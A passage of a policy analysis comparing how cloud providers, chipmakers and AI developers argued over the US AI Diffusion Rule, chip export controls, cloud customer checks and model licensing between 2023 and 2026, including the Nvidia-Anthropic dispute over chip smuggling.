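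It would have covered less than it seems. Glueck was thinking of data centers with hundreds of thousands of chips, which use too much power to hide. If the government had asked only about clusters that large, it could have missed a cluster of 50,000 H100s, which could reach BSA's suggested threshold in about two months. Power use also doesn't reveal who is renting a data center.

By February, Glueck had the final text, and *America Last?* (Glueck, 2025) concentrated on the conditions for approved operators, which Microsoft wanted to keep. They included FedRAMP High, the US government's own cloud security standard. Glueck wrote that no data center abroad met it, because it requires sites to be under US jurisdiction. If so, no foreign site could have qualified, which BIS can hardly have intended in a program for building abroad. An exception for location would have solved that problem, but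 it would not have removed the cost of upgrading ordinary commercial sites to a standard for government data.

Glueck also made a sound criticism of percentage limits. He objected that a company could earn the right to put more chips in India by adding chips in Texas, even though this did nothing to make the chips in India safer.

Glueck overstated the effect of the limits. He divided the 25 percent limit for all of Tier 2 by the 7 percent limit for any one country, and claimed that the rule effectively shrank Tier 2 to about three and a half countries and left most countries with nothing. But a company did not have to use its maximum in any country. One with a million identical chips could have divided its Tier 2 share equally among Glueck's 143 countries, with about 1,750 chips in each.

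Glueck's most important claim was that cloud companies already know "exactly where these GPUs are and how they are being used." The claim about location is persuasive, because a chip in Oracle's own data center is much harder to smuggle into China than one it has sold to an unfamiliar reseller. But the claim about use is doubtful. Ten months earlier BSA, whose members include Oracle, had told Commerce that providers lack the technical ability to tell what customers are using large amounts of computing for.

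Each claim can be true of a different kind of service. A company that runs its own accounting software knows what the chips are doing, while one that rents out bare servers may know only how busy they are. Knowing where the chips are does little to control who uses them remotely.

Glueck wanted an ordinary proposed rule with public comments instead. He wrote that American industry did not oppose "greater export controls in this space," and he supported keeping the newest chips from China. He objected to extending controls to most of the world.

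### Google and Amazon on the Diffusion Rule

In a March 2025 filing on the administration's planned AI strategy, posted by Communications Litigation Today, Google supported export controls that target "the most pertinent risks" but warned that the Diffusion Rule might impose "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers." Fortune (2025) concluded that Google did not like the rule at all, though it considered the security goals valid. Google's complaint was about the companies that would have to follow the rule, whereas Smith had written mainly about the countries and customers that would get fewer chips.

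Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said at about the same time as Microsoft that without changes, American companies would "basically give up that business" to other countries that could supply the chips, according to TipRanks, citing Bloomberg. His argument closely resembled Smith's, but his reported remarks do not include Smith's support for keeping the security conditions. In July, Amazon welcomed the administration's AI strategy and emphasized energy and data center construction.

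### Whether approved status favored the largest clouds

According to Glueck, government supporters of the draft claimed it would protect American hyperscalers from global competition. He replied that Oracle did not need the help. Smaller companies had reason to worry about that protection, since approved-operator status could have made it harder for them to compete with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

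The security conditions would have favored large companies, because much of the cost of meeting them does not depend on the number of chips. If audits, guards and staff vetting added $10 million a year to the cost of a site, that would be $100 a year per chip at a site with 100,000 chips, but $5,000 at a site with 2,000. A large company can also use the same lawyers and security specialists for applications and audits in many countries.

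The effect of the caps is less clear. Under universal status, a company with 50,000 identical chips could have put only 3,500 in one Tier 2 country. But it could have applied instead for national status, which had the same ceiling for every company. By the third quarter of 2025, only a company with more than about 1.1 million H100s worldwide would have had a higher ceiling under universal status than under national status. Small buyers could also have used the low-volume exception without becoming approved operators.

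Universal status still had the advantage of requiring only one approval, whereas a neocloud that wanted to build in India, Poland and Brazil under national status would have needed three. Large companies were therefore likely to find it easier to expand, although the numerical limits did not always favor them.

Oracle, Google, Amazon and Microsoft all criticized the rule, but they could have disliked its limits on their own growth even if it also held back their rivals. Microsoft's plan might have given the largest companies a bigger advantage than the published rule would have, because it would have removed the caps on them and kept the conditions that cost small operators more per chip. Smith did not propose any concession for smaller operators in his post.

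There is little direct evidence of what smaller companies thought of approved status. CoreWeave told the Senate committee that regulatory uncertainty falls hardest on newer companies (U.S. Senate), but it was talking about export controls, energy policy and differing state laws together, not specifically about the Diffusion Rule. Cloudflare (2025), which runs a global network but is not one of the largest clouds, asked the administration to revise the FedRAMP program. This lends some support to Glueck's view that FedRAMP was a poor foundation for an export rule.

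The 2024 cloud proposal had raised a similar concern. Voci warned that identification programs would be too expensive for many small providers and proposed lighter duties for them if Commerce insisted on a rule. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024) filed its own comments on behalf of mostly small and medium providers. It also signed the joint letter with associations that represent much larger companies, so the opposition included groups representing both small and large companies.

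Large providers would still have found the proposed exemption easier to use. CCIA wrote that leading providers already had systems for detecting and responding to abuse. A small company might have had to build such a system first. So the associations' preferred alternative to identity checks could also have helped the largest clouds, even though they had not asked for the rule.

### Support for customer checks after January 2025

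None of the four companies appears to have defended a general KYC rule for cloud customers after January 2025. Microsoft came closest, since an operator can hardly keep adversaries away from its AI services without checking who is using them. But this would have been a condition of receiving advanced chips, not a duty to identify every customer. A Brazilian retailer renting an ordinary server in Virginia would have had to prove its identity under the 2024 proposal, but not under Microsoft's plan for the Diffusion Rule.

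Oracle's idea of identifying the customers of very large clusters was even narrower. Google and Amazon objected to the Diffusion Rule because of its burdens and the business they might lose, and neither is known to have asked for customer verification instead. None of this reversed the companies' earlier positions, since Google had opposed a general duty to verify customers in 2021 and Amazon had in 2024, and Microsoft had already asked for a more targeted duty before Trump returned to office.

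The companies were more divided over export licenses. Microsoft would have let the government decide which data centers could receive advanced chips in much of the world, as long as it did not limit their number. Glueck wanted controls to focus on China and dangerous uses. Google supported controls in principle but did not endorse the conditions Microsoft wanted to keep. Jassy's reported remarks were about lost sales in friendly countries, not whether to restrict sales to China.

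Developer licenses played almost no part in the argument. Smith did not repeat the 2023 licensing proposal in his February post. Glueck objected to a different kind of license, one for exporting model weights. He ridiculed the draft's controls on models, pointing out that BIS would restrict a closed model but exempt the identical model if its developer published it.

By the end of 2025 the trade associations were also talking more about exports. In December, CCIA (2025) urged Commerce to adopt a "flexible and proactive strategy" for selling American AI infrastructure, services and devices abroad. In 2024 the association had warned that identity checks would hurt American providers' ability to compete. It still argued from competitiveness, but it was now commenting on a government program to promote exports rather than a proposal to restrict its members.

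## Chipmakers' case against worldwide chip licensing

Nvidia, AMD and their trade association argued that the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement would help China's chipmakers, because customers that American companies had to turn away would buy from Huawei or another Chinese supplier.

### What chipmakers said about the rule

Nvidia lobbied unsuccessfully against the rule before its publication, according to Fortune (2025). When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the rule on January 13, 2025, Nvidia called it "misguided" and a "sweeping overreach." Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, wrote that it would "do nothing to enhance U.S. security" and would control technology already available in gaming PCs. He also praised the first Trump administration, a week before Trump returned to office.

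Finkle's point about gaming PCs was valid but minor. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 5,300, just over the rule's threshold of 4,800. A buyer outside Tier 3 could have imported about 5,000 of these cards a year under the low-volume exception. Distributors would have had more trouble than gamers because the exception did not cover transfers within a country.

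The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025), published the same day, complained that BIS had rushed out the rule without meaningful advice from industry. It warned of "ceding strategic markets to our competitors." In its formal comments in April, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) accepted export controls as a national security tool but asked for a "re-think" of the rule.

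Some of its objections were practical. One large cloud company could use up a country's whole allocation, which would give companies a reason to apply early and ask for more chips than they needed. India and Luxembourg would get the same allocation. Chips could also count more than once during manufacturing. A chip that went to Malaysia for packaging and then to Singapore for testing might use up part of both countries' allocations without reaching a data center in either.

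The association also noted that some members' chips had become almost four times as powerful in two years. At that rate, the low-volume limit of about 1,700 H100s would soon cover only about 425 new chips with the same total computing power. The association incorrectly said that Tier 2 included more than 20 NATO allies, when it included 19.

AMD took a milder line. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, told the Senate Commerce Committee on May 8 that foreign partners without access to American platforms would adopt alternatives that were "less advanced today" but would mature (Su 2025, *Testimony for the Record*). She asked for clear rules that served both competitiveness and security. When Senator Maria Cantwell asked about export strategy, Su said that allies "in the very broadest sense" should get American technology "with the appropriate controls in place" (Senate Commerce Committee, *At Hearing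 with Industry Leaders, Cantwell Seeks to Accelerate U.S. Leadership*). She did not specify those controls in that answer.

AMD had just taken an $800 million inventory charge because of export controls and projected $1.5 billion in losses, Tom's Hardware reported in *After projecting losses of $1.5 billion*. Those losses came from restrictions on sales to China, which were separate from the Diffusion Rule.

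### Jensen Huang's remarks in May 2025

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke more freely after BIS said it would not enforce the rule. On May 17, 2025, four days after the announcement, he told Bloomberg in Taipei that "limiting American technology around the world is precisely wrong" (Droulers 2025, *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*).

On May 21 Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said that "all in all, the export control was a failure." BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO praises Trump move to scrap some AI export curbs* (2025) presented this as a judgment of the Diffusion Rule. But a partial transcript in Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure* (2025) shows that Huang was discussing sales to China, especially of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made to comply with earlier controls. The Trump administration had itself restricted the H20 in April.

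In the same session, Huang called the decision to drop the Diffusion Rule "a great reversal of a wrong policy" and said the rule had assumed that the United States was the only provider of AI technology. BIS did not need to assume that much, because limits on American chips could still slow a buyer down if other suppliers had few chips to sell.

#### "No evidence of any AI chip diversion"

In the May 17 interview, Huang also said, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." He said that a Grace Blackwell system, Nvidia's newest product at the time, weighed nearly two tons and would not fit in a backpack. He added that customers monitored themselves carefully because they wanted to keep buying from Nvidia.

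A server's weight does little to prevent smuggling, since freight companies move heavier things every day. A smuggler can have servers delivered openly to a company in Malaysia and then send them on to China with false paperwork. Many of the chips in demand were also older models that come in much smaller machines. Singapore authorities were already investigating possible diversion when Huang spoke.

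Prosecutors have since brought several cases, which Senator Elizabeth Warren listed in a June 2026 letter to Nvidia published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). On November 20, 2025, the Justice Department announced arrests over shipments through Malaysia and Thailand. Bloomberg published another denial of diversion by Huang the same day. In December the department described a network that had exported, or tried to export, $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. In March 2026 it charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert servers worth about $510 million.

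Huang told senators in December 2026 that he now believed smuggling was happening, and that he had learned in 2024 of a US investigation into one customer, Megaspeed (NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). An investigation does not prove diversion, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, but Huang had more reason for doubt in May 2025 than his statement that month suggested.

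The total amount of smuggling is unknown. The two cases with dollar figures add up to $670 million, or 0.3 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026, but prosecutors find only some of the smuggling. Warren also cited Culper Research, which alleged that China accounted for more than 20 percent of Nvidia's computing revenue that year, through smuggling and intermediaries in Southeast Asia. Culper is a short seller, so it profits if Nvidia's share price falls.

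### Whether refused buyers would turn to Chinese suppliers

Chipmakers argued that customers who could not get American chips would buy Chinese ones. As evidence, the Semiconductor Industry Association cited news reports about Alibaba Cloud offering AI models abroad and Huawei opening a data center in Egypt. These reports showed that Chinese cloud companies wanted foreign customers, but not that they had enough chips to serve them. The Huawei report dated from May 2024, eight months before the rule.

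As evidence, Huang said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95 percent to 50 percent in four years, with Chinese technology making up the rest. Nvidia's revenue from customers headquartered in China nevertheless doubled between its 2024 and 2025 fiscal years. Both figures could be right if the Chinese market was growing quickly, with buyers taking more chips from both Nvidia and its Chinese rivals.

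Warren's letter quotes Huang as saying in April 2026 that Nvidia's market share in China had "dropped to zero." But US refusals to allow sales were no longer the only reason. The US government licensed some H20 sales in August 2025, and Nvidia earned only about $60 million from them. In February 2026 the government began licensing small numbers of the more powerful H200. As of late April, Nvidia had earned nothing from those licenses and did not know whether China would let the chips in (Nvidia 2026).

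Chipmakers can fairly say that years of restrictions gave Beijing a reason to favor domestic suppliers, but if so, lifting the restrictions may not bring Chinese customers back.

None of this is much evidence about Poland or India. BIS never enforced the rule's limits there, so there was no large group of refused buyers whose choices could test the prediction.

### Whether Chinese suppliers had enough chips

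Buyers can switch to Chinese chips only if Chinese suppliers have enough to sell. In June 2025 Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and would probably sell most or all of them in China. Even if each chip had matched an H100, that output would have filled the Diffusion Rule's three-year allocations for only four countries. The estimate weakens the case that Chinese suppliers were ready to take over the market outside China in 2025, though it is a poor guide to later years because Huawei has been expanding production.

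The Semiconductor Industry Association had asked the government for a "verifiable assessment" of whether comparable foreign products were available in large enough quantities to make American controls ineffective. By Kessler's figures, too few were available to do so.

Like Oracle's Glueck, Huang argued that buyers can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, and he noted that China has plenty of land and fairly cheap power. But using more chips makes a shortage worse. If it takes four Huawei chips to replace one from Nvidia, 200,000 Huawei chips replace only 50,000 Nvidia chips.

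The smuggling cases point the same way. People do not usually risk prison to import something they can easily buy at home.

Huang also argued that controls had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy, and the government support" to develop faster. This is a serious long-term concern because sales that Nvidia loses can fund a competitor's research. In the short term, that revenue helps less if factories cannot make more chips, and separate controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China.

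### Whether American technology would lose its place as the standard

Chipmakers worried about losing software developers as well as sales. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips, because so many computers already run it. Developers who cannot get Nvidia's chips may learn to write for Huawei's instead, and each program they write makes Huawei's chips more useful to the next buyer. Huang said half of the world's AI researchers were in China and that he wanted them to build on Nvidia, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek had done.

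That argument is reasonable against cutting off China but weaker against the Diffusion Rule. Under the rule's low-volume exception, a university or start-up in Brazil could have bought more than enough chips for its programmers to keep using CUDA. The rule was more likely to push away large foreign cloud companies, which need to know that they can expand.

Sales since then show no sign of American chips losing their place outside China. In the quarter to October 25, 2026, Nvidia's data center revenue was $107.6 billion, 110 percent more than a year earlier. Its forecast for the next quarter assumed no revenue from data center computing chips in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). But buyers in a shortage take whatever chips they can get, and chipmakers could credit some of the growth to the decision not to enforce the caps. Su also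 set no deadline for her prediction that alternatives would mature, so a year and a half of strong sales cannot refute it.

### The case for keeping controls

Supporters of the controls could also cite Nvidia's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held that November, in which the company reported that "the clouds are sold out" and that customers were fully using even its older chips. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, refusing a customer in Abu Dhabi need not reduce its sales, because a customer in Texas will buy the chip instead.

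Six months earlier, Huang had told Bloomberg that with proper forecasting Nvidia could build enough "for everyone." He may be right over several years. Secwatch.observer reports that Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter of 2026. A company that expects fewer foreign customers will order less factory capacity, so export limits could reduce its later sales even if they don't affect sales during a shortage.

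In July 2025 Warren and the Republican senator Mike Rounds asked the administration to reinstate some provisions of the Diffusion Rule. They argued that export controls discourage companies from moving critical technology abroad and help prevent its misuse (Senate Banking Committee 2025). David Feith, a former senior director for technology on the National Security Council, described export controls in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee as important to preserving America's technological, economic and security advantages over China (Feith 2026).

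### Nvidia's revenue and its commercial interest

In its annual report for the year ending in January 2026, Nvidia (2026) broke down revenue by where its customers are headquartered. The table shows those figures alongside Nvidia's data center revenue.

| Period | Data center revenue | Revenue from customers headquartered in China | China's share of total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2024 | $47.5 billion | $12.3 billion | 20% |
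| Year to January 2025 | $115.2 billion | $25.0 billion | 19% |
| Year to January 2026 | $193.7 billion | $19.7 billion | 9% |
| Quarter to April 2026 | $75.2 billion | $4.6 billion | 6% |

The China figures include Hong Kong and cover every kind of product, including gaming cards. They also assign revenue by where Nvidia's direct customer is based. Revenue from chips that a Taiwanese manufacturer builds into servers for a Chinese company therefore counts as Taiwanese, and revenue from chips in servers that a Hong Kong company sells to a German bank counts as Chinese. Fortune's January 2025 figure of 17 percent for China predates this way of counting.

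As their commercial interest would predict, chipmakers opposed a rule that would have limited how many chips they could sell. That interest also helps explain why the Semiconductor Industry Association, unlike Microsoft, objected to approved status for large cloud companies, warning that it could create a "global oligopoly." Hyperscalers already buy about half of Nvidia's data center products, and some design competing chips, so Nvidia is better off if neoclouds and foreign companies can buy too.

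Current revenue is a poorer guide to how hard a company will lobby. Huang kept pressing for access to China even as Nvidia's sales there shrank and its other business boomed, because he was looking at future sales. In May 2025 he guessed that the Chinese market would be worth about $50 billion the next year, twice what Nvidia had earned from Chinese customers in its best year until then. By autumn 2026, Nvidia's data center business was earning $50 billion in about six weeks.

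Commercial interest does not explain why Nvidia and AMD spoke differently about export controls either. Both wanted to sell more chips abroad, and both had lost money on China. AMD's Su spoke of balance and appropriate controls, while Nvidia's Huang called limits on American technology "precisely wrong." AMD may simply have preferred a quieter approach.

### Whether chipmakers changed their minds

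There is little sign that chipmakers changed their positions on worldwide licensing after January 2025. Nvidia opposed the Diffusion Rule before its publication, on the day of its release and after BIS dropped it. AMD told the Senate about its work to prevent diversion in September 2024 (*Testimony of Tiffany Scurry*, 2024), and AMD's Su still accepted controls eight months later. The Semiconductor Industry Association asked for a better rule throughout. Nvidia changed its account of smuggling, and in 2026 it was reportedly limiting some of its own cloud customers, but neither amounted to support for worldwide licensing.

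The chipmakers' arguments changed less than the administration they were addressing. The Biden administration had published the rule over Nvidia's objections. Under Trump, BIS dropped it in the same month that Huang traveled to the Middle East with the president's delegation. The trip shows that Nvidia had access to the administration, but it does not prove that Nvidia caused the decision. Cloud companies had also asked for changes, and the administration had its own reasons to reject a Biden policy.

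Nvidia's influence also had limits. The administration restricted the H20 only a month before it dropped the Diffusion Rule, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and canceled orders. The government later allowed H200 sales to China, but it required each chip to pass through the United States for inspection, and Nvidia would owe a 25 percent tariff there.

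## AI developers on licensing and export controls

OpenAI proposed in 2023 that the government license the most powerful AI models, but in 2025 it argued against requiring prior approval. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wanted to keep and tighten the AI Diffusion Rule, and its position led to a public quarrel with Nvidia.

### Altman's testimony in 2023 and 2025

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on May 16, 2023. He suggested that the government might require licenses and tests for the "development and release of AI models" once they became capable enough, according to BigDATAwire (2023). When Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to name two or three reforms they would make, Altman first proposed an agency to license the most powerful systems, with authority to "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety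 standards," according to The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023). He also wanted safety standards and independent audits.

Altman raised the idea of licenses himself, as Kennedy's question did not mention them. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the senators who supported a federal AI agency at the hearing included the Republican Lindsey Graham and the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker.

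On May 8, 2025, Altman appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee with AMD's Lisa Su, CoreWeave's Michael Intrator and Microsoft's Smith. The chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be if America followed the European Union and created a "heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI." Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous." He said that a developer needs computing, algorithms and data, and that if rules held American companies back on any of these, people would use a better product from somewhere else.

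Su and Smith agreed with him. Smith also warned against "preapproval requirements including at state levels," although Microsoft had proposed licensing in 2023. Intrator complained only about a patchwork of rules.

Cruz's question was leading, since hardly anyone would defend a "heavy handed" process. He also exaggerated what the EU requires. Its AI Act makes developers of the most capable general-purpose models notify regulators, assess risks and report serious incidents, but they generally do not need a regulator's approval before release.

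When Senator Brian Schatz asked that day whether self-regulation was sufficient, Altman said no. He thought some policy was good, but he had become more afraid of it going too far "as I have learned more about how the world works." He also agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar that regulation should depend on risk. When asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency, needed to set technical standards, the other three witnesses said yes, while Altman said standards could be helpful but weren't necessary.

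Even so, this was a reversal. In 2023 Altman had spoken of licensing the "release of AI models," which would require government approval before release. That wording suggests he did not mean a license for the company, like a bank charter, which would not require officials to approve each model. Even if he meant a company license, he did not offer a lighter license as an alternative in 2025. Lima-Strong called the hearing a notable shift in posture for Altman and some other industry leaders. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, thezvi quotes the AI policy commentator Peter Wildeford, who also contrasted the two appearances.

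Why Altman changed his mind is less clear. He may have learned from experience, as he told Schatz, or he may have adapted to a government that wanted to hear about building data centers. OpenAI had also become a much larger business, with more than 500 million people using ChatGPT every week. His answer to Cruz was deliberate, since OpenAI had already proposed a voluntary alternative in writing.

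### What developers proposed instead of a license

In February 2025 the White House asked for public comment on the AI Action Plan that Trump had ordered in January. OpenAI's submission (Lehane, 2025) proposed that companies partner with the Commerce Department on a "purely voluntary and optional basis." Companies would keep the government informed about risks and new capabilities, and could test models at secure federal sites. In return they would get classified intelligence about threats, an easier path to government contracts, and protection from state laws on the security of the most advanced models.

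Lehane counted 781 AI bills in the states that year, so protection from state laws would have been a valuable reward for joining the partnership. A company that stayed out could still have released any model, but it would have had to follow whatever laws the states enacted. OpenAI acknowledged that only Congress could override state law.

Anthropic (2025) wanted the government to be able to test any powerful model, foreign or domestic, for potential uses such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. It wrote that if the evidence showed critical national security risks, developers "should be required" to test for them. It asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body that tested models under voluntary agreements.

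A testing requirement is weaker than a licensing requirement. The government could require Anthropic to test whether a model helps people make bioweapons, but Anthropic could then release the model whatever the result, unless another rule prevented it. In its testing proposals, Anthropic did not say what should happen to a model that did badly. The proposals were roughly in line with its earlier position, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recommended testing and auditing to the Senate in July 2023.

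In its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), Google asked the federal government to regulate particular uses of AI, under existing laws where possible, and to override state laws on the most advanced models. Google had never been as enthusiastic as Altman about a licensing agency. In June 2023 it told the Commerce Department that it preferred to leave AI to existing regulators, with NIST coordinating them. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* reported that Google also argued developers should not be responsible when customers misuse their models.

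### Their positions on chips and cloud customers

The same submissions covered export controls. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google differed most over the limits on chips for friendly countries.

| Issue | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country tiers | Keep three, but move many more countries into Tier 1 | Keep them | No separate position |
| Caps | End country caps | Keep them, and reduce the purchases allowed without a license | No separate position, but objected to the burden on US cloud companies |
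| Security conditions | Strict conditions on data centers and their owners | Agreements with governments, and new standards for AI data centers | Supported common security standards, not specific export conditions |
| Checks on cloud customers | No general duty to identify them | No general duty to identify them | No general duty to identify them |
| Federal override of state AI laws | Yes, for companies in the voluntary partnership | Did not ask for it | Yes, for laws on the most advanced models |

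OpenAI would have kept the rule's tiers but changed which countries belonged in them. Lehane wanted to limit Tier 2 to countries with a history of letting controlled chips reach Tier 3. Countries that committed to "democratic AI principles" and presented little risk of diversion would join Tier 1. Poland and Switzerland would presumably have moved to Tier 1.

The two tests can conflict, because a country can have excellent customs officers and an authoritarian government, or poor customs officers and a democratic one. OpenAI did not explain how to weigh the two tests, and two months later it announced a large data center project in the United Arab Emirates, which is not a democracy.

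OpenAI's proposal would have required data center operators to have no relationships with the militaries or intelligence services of Tier 3 countries, use no Chinese AI chips, and remain under the control of companies from Tier 1 countries. Buyers in Tier 2 countries could get advanced chips if they met these conditions and added further safeguards, including mechanisms in the hardware to prevent diversion. Fortune noted that OpenAI also suggested a global ban on Huawei's chips.

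Lehane also wanted to ban the use of these data centers for Tier 3 military or intelligence missions. An operator could hardly comply without knowing something about its customers. But as with Microsoft's plan, this condition would have applied only to certain data centers and would not have required verifying everyone who rents a server.

Google's views on the details are less clear. It promised a fuller analysis of the Diffusion Rule by the May 15 comment deadline, but two days before the deadline the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the rule. In March, Google had asked for faster licensing and a better-funded BIS that would use AI to detect smuggling, so it was not objecting to enforcement itself.

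Most of Meta's submission dealt with a different concern, that the government would restrict models whose weights developers publish, such as its own Llama models. Meta wrote that export controls on these models would let Chinese companies like DeepSeek set the world's AI standard. Platformer pointed out that Meta did not mention that researchers had used Llama to build applications for the Chinese military. Platformer's article quotes nothing from Meta on tiers, caps, security conditions, customer checks or state law.

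The Diffusion Rule exempted published weights, so Meta was defending an exemption it already had. Anthropic, which does not publish its weights, asked for "appropriate export restrictions on certain model weights." OpenAI was lukewarm about such controls, adding "if any" when it referred to them.

Anthropic and OpenAI were closer on sales to China. Anthropic asked the government to restrict Nvidia's H20, the weaker chip made for the Chinese market. It said the H20 is worse than an H100 for the first stage of training but very good at generating text. Developers need that ability for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model produces many answers and learns from the better ones. OpenAI's Lehane suggested extending controls to chips for running models at large scale and for reinforcement learning. That description fits the H20, though he did not name it.

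### Anthropic's case for keeping and tightening the rule

The administration restricted the H20 chip in April, and Anthropic praised the decision. In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), sent to BIS on April 29, Anthropic "strongly" supported the rule and asked BIS to keep every compliance deadline even if the agency revised the text. It argued that any pause would give Chinese companies time to stockpile chips. They had ordered about 1.3 million H20s, worth $16 billion, before the April restriction.

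Anthropic reasoned that a model's abilities depend heavily on how much computing goes into training it. It expected AI systems as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields to appear as early as late 2026 or 2027, so delaying China by a few years could matter a great deal. DeepSeek's founder had said the chip embargo was his company's main constraint, and that Chinese developers might need up to four times as much computing as American ones to get the same result.

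It also cited estimates by the research group Epoch AI that, since late 2021, American developers had increased the computing in their largest training runs fivefold each year and Chinese developers threefold. At those rates the gap widens by two-thirds every year. Anthropic wrote that export controls had "seemingly" caused the slowdown in China. The restrictions on AI chips may have prolonged the slowdown, but they cannot have started it, because they began in October 2022, almost a year after it did.

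Anthropic argued for a worldwide license requirement, rather than one aimed at China, because of shell companies. If BIS requires a license only for certain countries, a Chinese buyer can set up a company in Malaysia and order from there. The Diffusion Rule would have required approval for a large order from Malaysia too.

Anthropic also made a purely economic argument in the comment. It wrote that chips and electrical equipment were so scarce that companies could not build enough data centers both in the United States and abroad in the near term. It argued that without caps, the largest ones would go overseas for cheap energy and subsidies, as had happened with solar panels and batteries. Smith and Huang had argued that turning away foreign buyers would lose customers to China, but Anthropic thought those buyers would invest in American data centers instead, because they could not get large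 numbers of advanced chips any other way.

#### The proposed changes

Anthropic wanted BIS to lower the low-volume exception's limit of about 1,700 H100s per buyer per year, a quantity it valued at $40 million. It did not propose a new limit, and suggested leaving the choice to the four members of the End-User Review Committee, the interagency group that approves validated end users.

Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), a summary published the next day, warned that smugglers could make several purchases just below the limit. Because the limit applied to each buyer's total for the year, they would have needed several shell companies to stay within it. Ten shell companies could together have imported 17,000 H100s, enough to perform 10^26 operations in about six months at 40 percent of peak speed. A lower limit would have forced smugglers to set up more shell companies,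 but it would also have required more universities and ordinary businesses to apply to BIS for a license. The Semiconductor Industry Association had complained that the existing limit was becoming too small as chips improved.

Another Anthropic proposal would have let Tier 2 countries with secure data centers and good export controls obtain more chips or move up a tier. Fortune had summarized Anthropic's March position as wanting tighter limits on Tier 2, but by April the company also wanted to loosen the rule for some of those countries.

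Under Anthropic's proposal, countries with a high risk of smuggling would have needed an agreement with Washington before hosting more than 50,000 chips from American companies. They would have had to align their export controls with American ones and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military. In March, Anthropic wanted the agreements to address smuggling, and in April it wanted them to cover Chinese remote access to computing as well. This was the closest it came to proposing a customer check, but the duty would have fallen on governments, which would then have had to decide what to require of their cloud companies.

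Finally, Anthropic wanted more money for BIS to enforce the rules. A worldwide license requirement would have done little good if officials had no time to examine the applications.

### Nvidia's reply and the smuggling record

In its case for export controls, Anthropic wrote that smugglers had hidden processors in prosthetic baby bumps and packed chips with live lobsters. On May 1, 2025, an Nvidia spokesperson told CNBC that American companies should focus on innovation instead of telling "tall tales" about smuggling "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" in this way. The spokesperson also accused supporters of the controls of trying to win by manipulating regulators.

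Both stories came from news reports, but they were poor evidence about AI chips. Anthropic's own footnote shows that the woman who faked a pregnancy was carrying more than 200 Intel processors for ordinary computers. The lobster shipment did contain Nvidia graphics processors, but only a few boxes, far fewer than a data center uses.

Another of Anthropic's examples was weaker than it looked. It described a South Korean company that had sent 53,000 banned American chips to China, worth $12 million, or about $230 each. Anthropic's own figures put an H100 at about $23,500, so these were not the chips that train large models.

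The better evidence was a criminal case in Singapore involving servers that prosecutors had valued at $390 million. Anthropic also cited reports of several smuggling operations with transactions above $100 million. Nvidia's mockery did not address the case or the reports.

US prosecutions since then, including the Supermicro case, have mostly supported Anthropic's view of the scale of chip smuggling. Some of the alleged shipments went through Malaysia and Thailand, where the Diffusion Rule would have required a license for large orders.

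It is less certain that the rule would have stopped these shipments, because a smuggler who lies to a server maker can also lie to BIS. But officials would have had a chance to check the buyer first, and a false application would have given prosecutors another document to use.

### Whether commercial interest explains Anthropic's position

Anthropic stood to gain from the policy it recommended. It competes with Chinese developers and needs very large numbers of chips, and it complained in its comment that supply was limiting American developers. If BIS had kept chips out of foreign data centers, more would have been available in the United States, perhaps at lower prices. Unlike chipmakers, Anthropic had no chip sales to lose.

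OpenAI had much the same interests, since it also competed with DeepSeek and was short of chips, but it asked the government to end the caps. The companies may have differed because OpenAI wanted to build data centers abroad. Self-interest could explain either position equally well, so it doesn't explain much unless it also accounts for why one company wanted foreign data centers more than the other.

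Anthropic also had reasons to oppose controls. Amazon and Google, which are major investors in the company and supply much of its computing, had both criticized the rule. A control on closed model weights would have applied to Anthropic's own future models when it wanted to run them abroad. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based. An executive told the Financial Times that this would cost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The decision also benefited Anthropic by making it harder for Chinese rivals to learn from Claude's answers.

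Anthropic continued to support chip export controls after Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in the company, which suggests that business relationships did not determine its position. Two months after the agreement, Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. In its July 2025 response to the AI Action Plan, Anthropic had likewise praised the plan while insisting that "strict export controls" remained crucial.

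Commercial interest probably made Anthropic's position easier to hold, but the company's belief that AI would soon become extremely powerful explains more of the position's details, such as the insistence on keeping the May deadline. The two explanations cannot be fully separated, because the belief also serves Anthropic's commercial interest: investors pay more for a company that may soon build such systems.

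### Auditors and a court test in 2026

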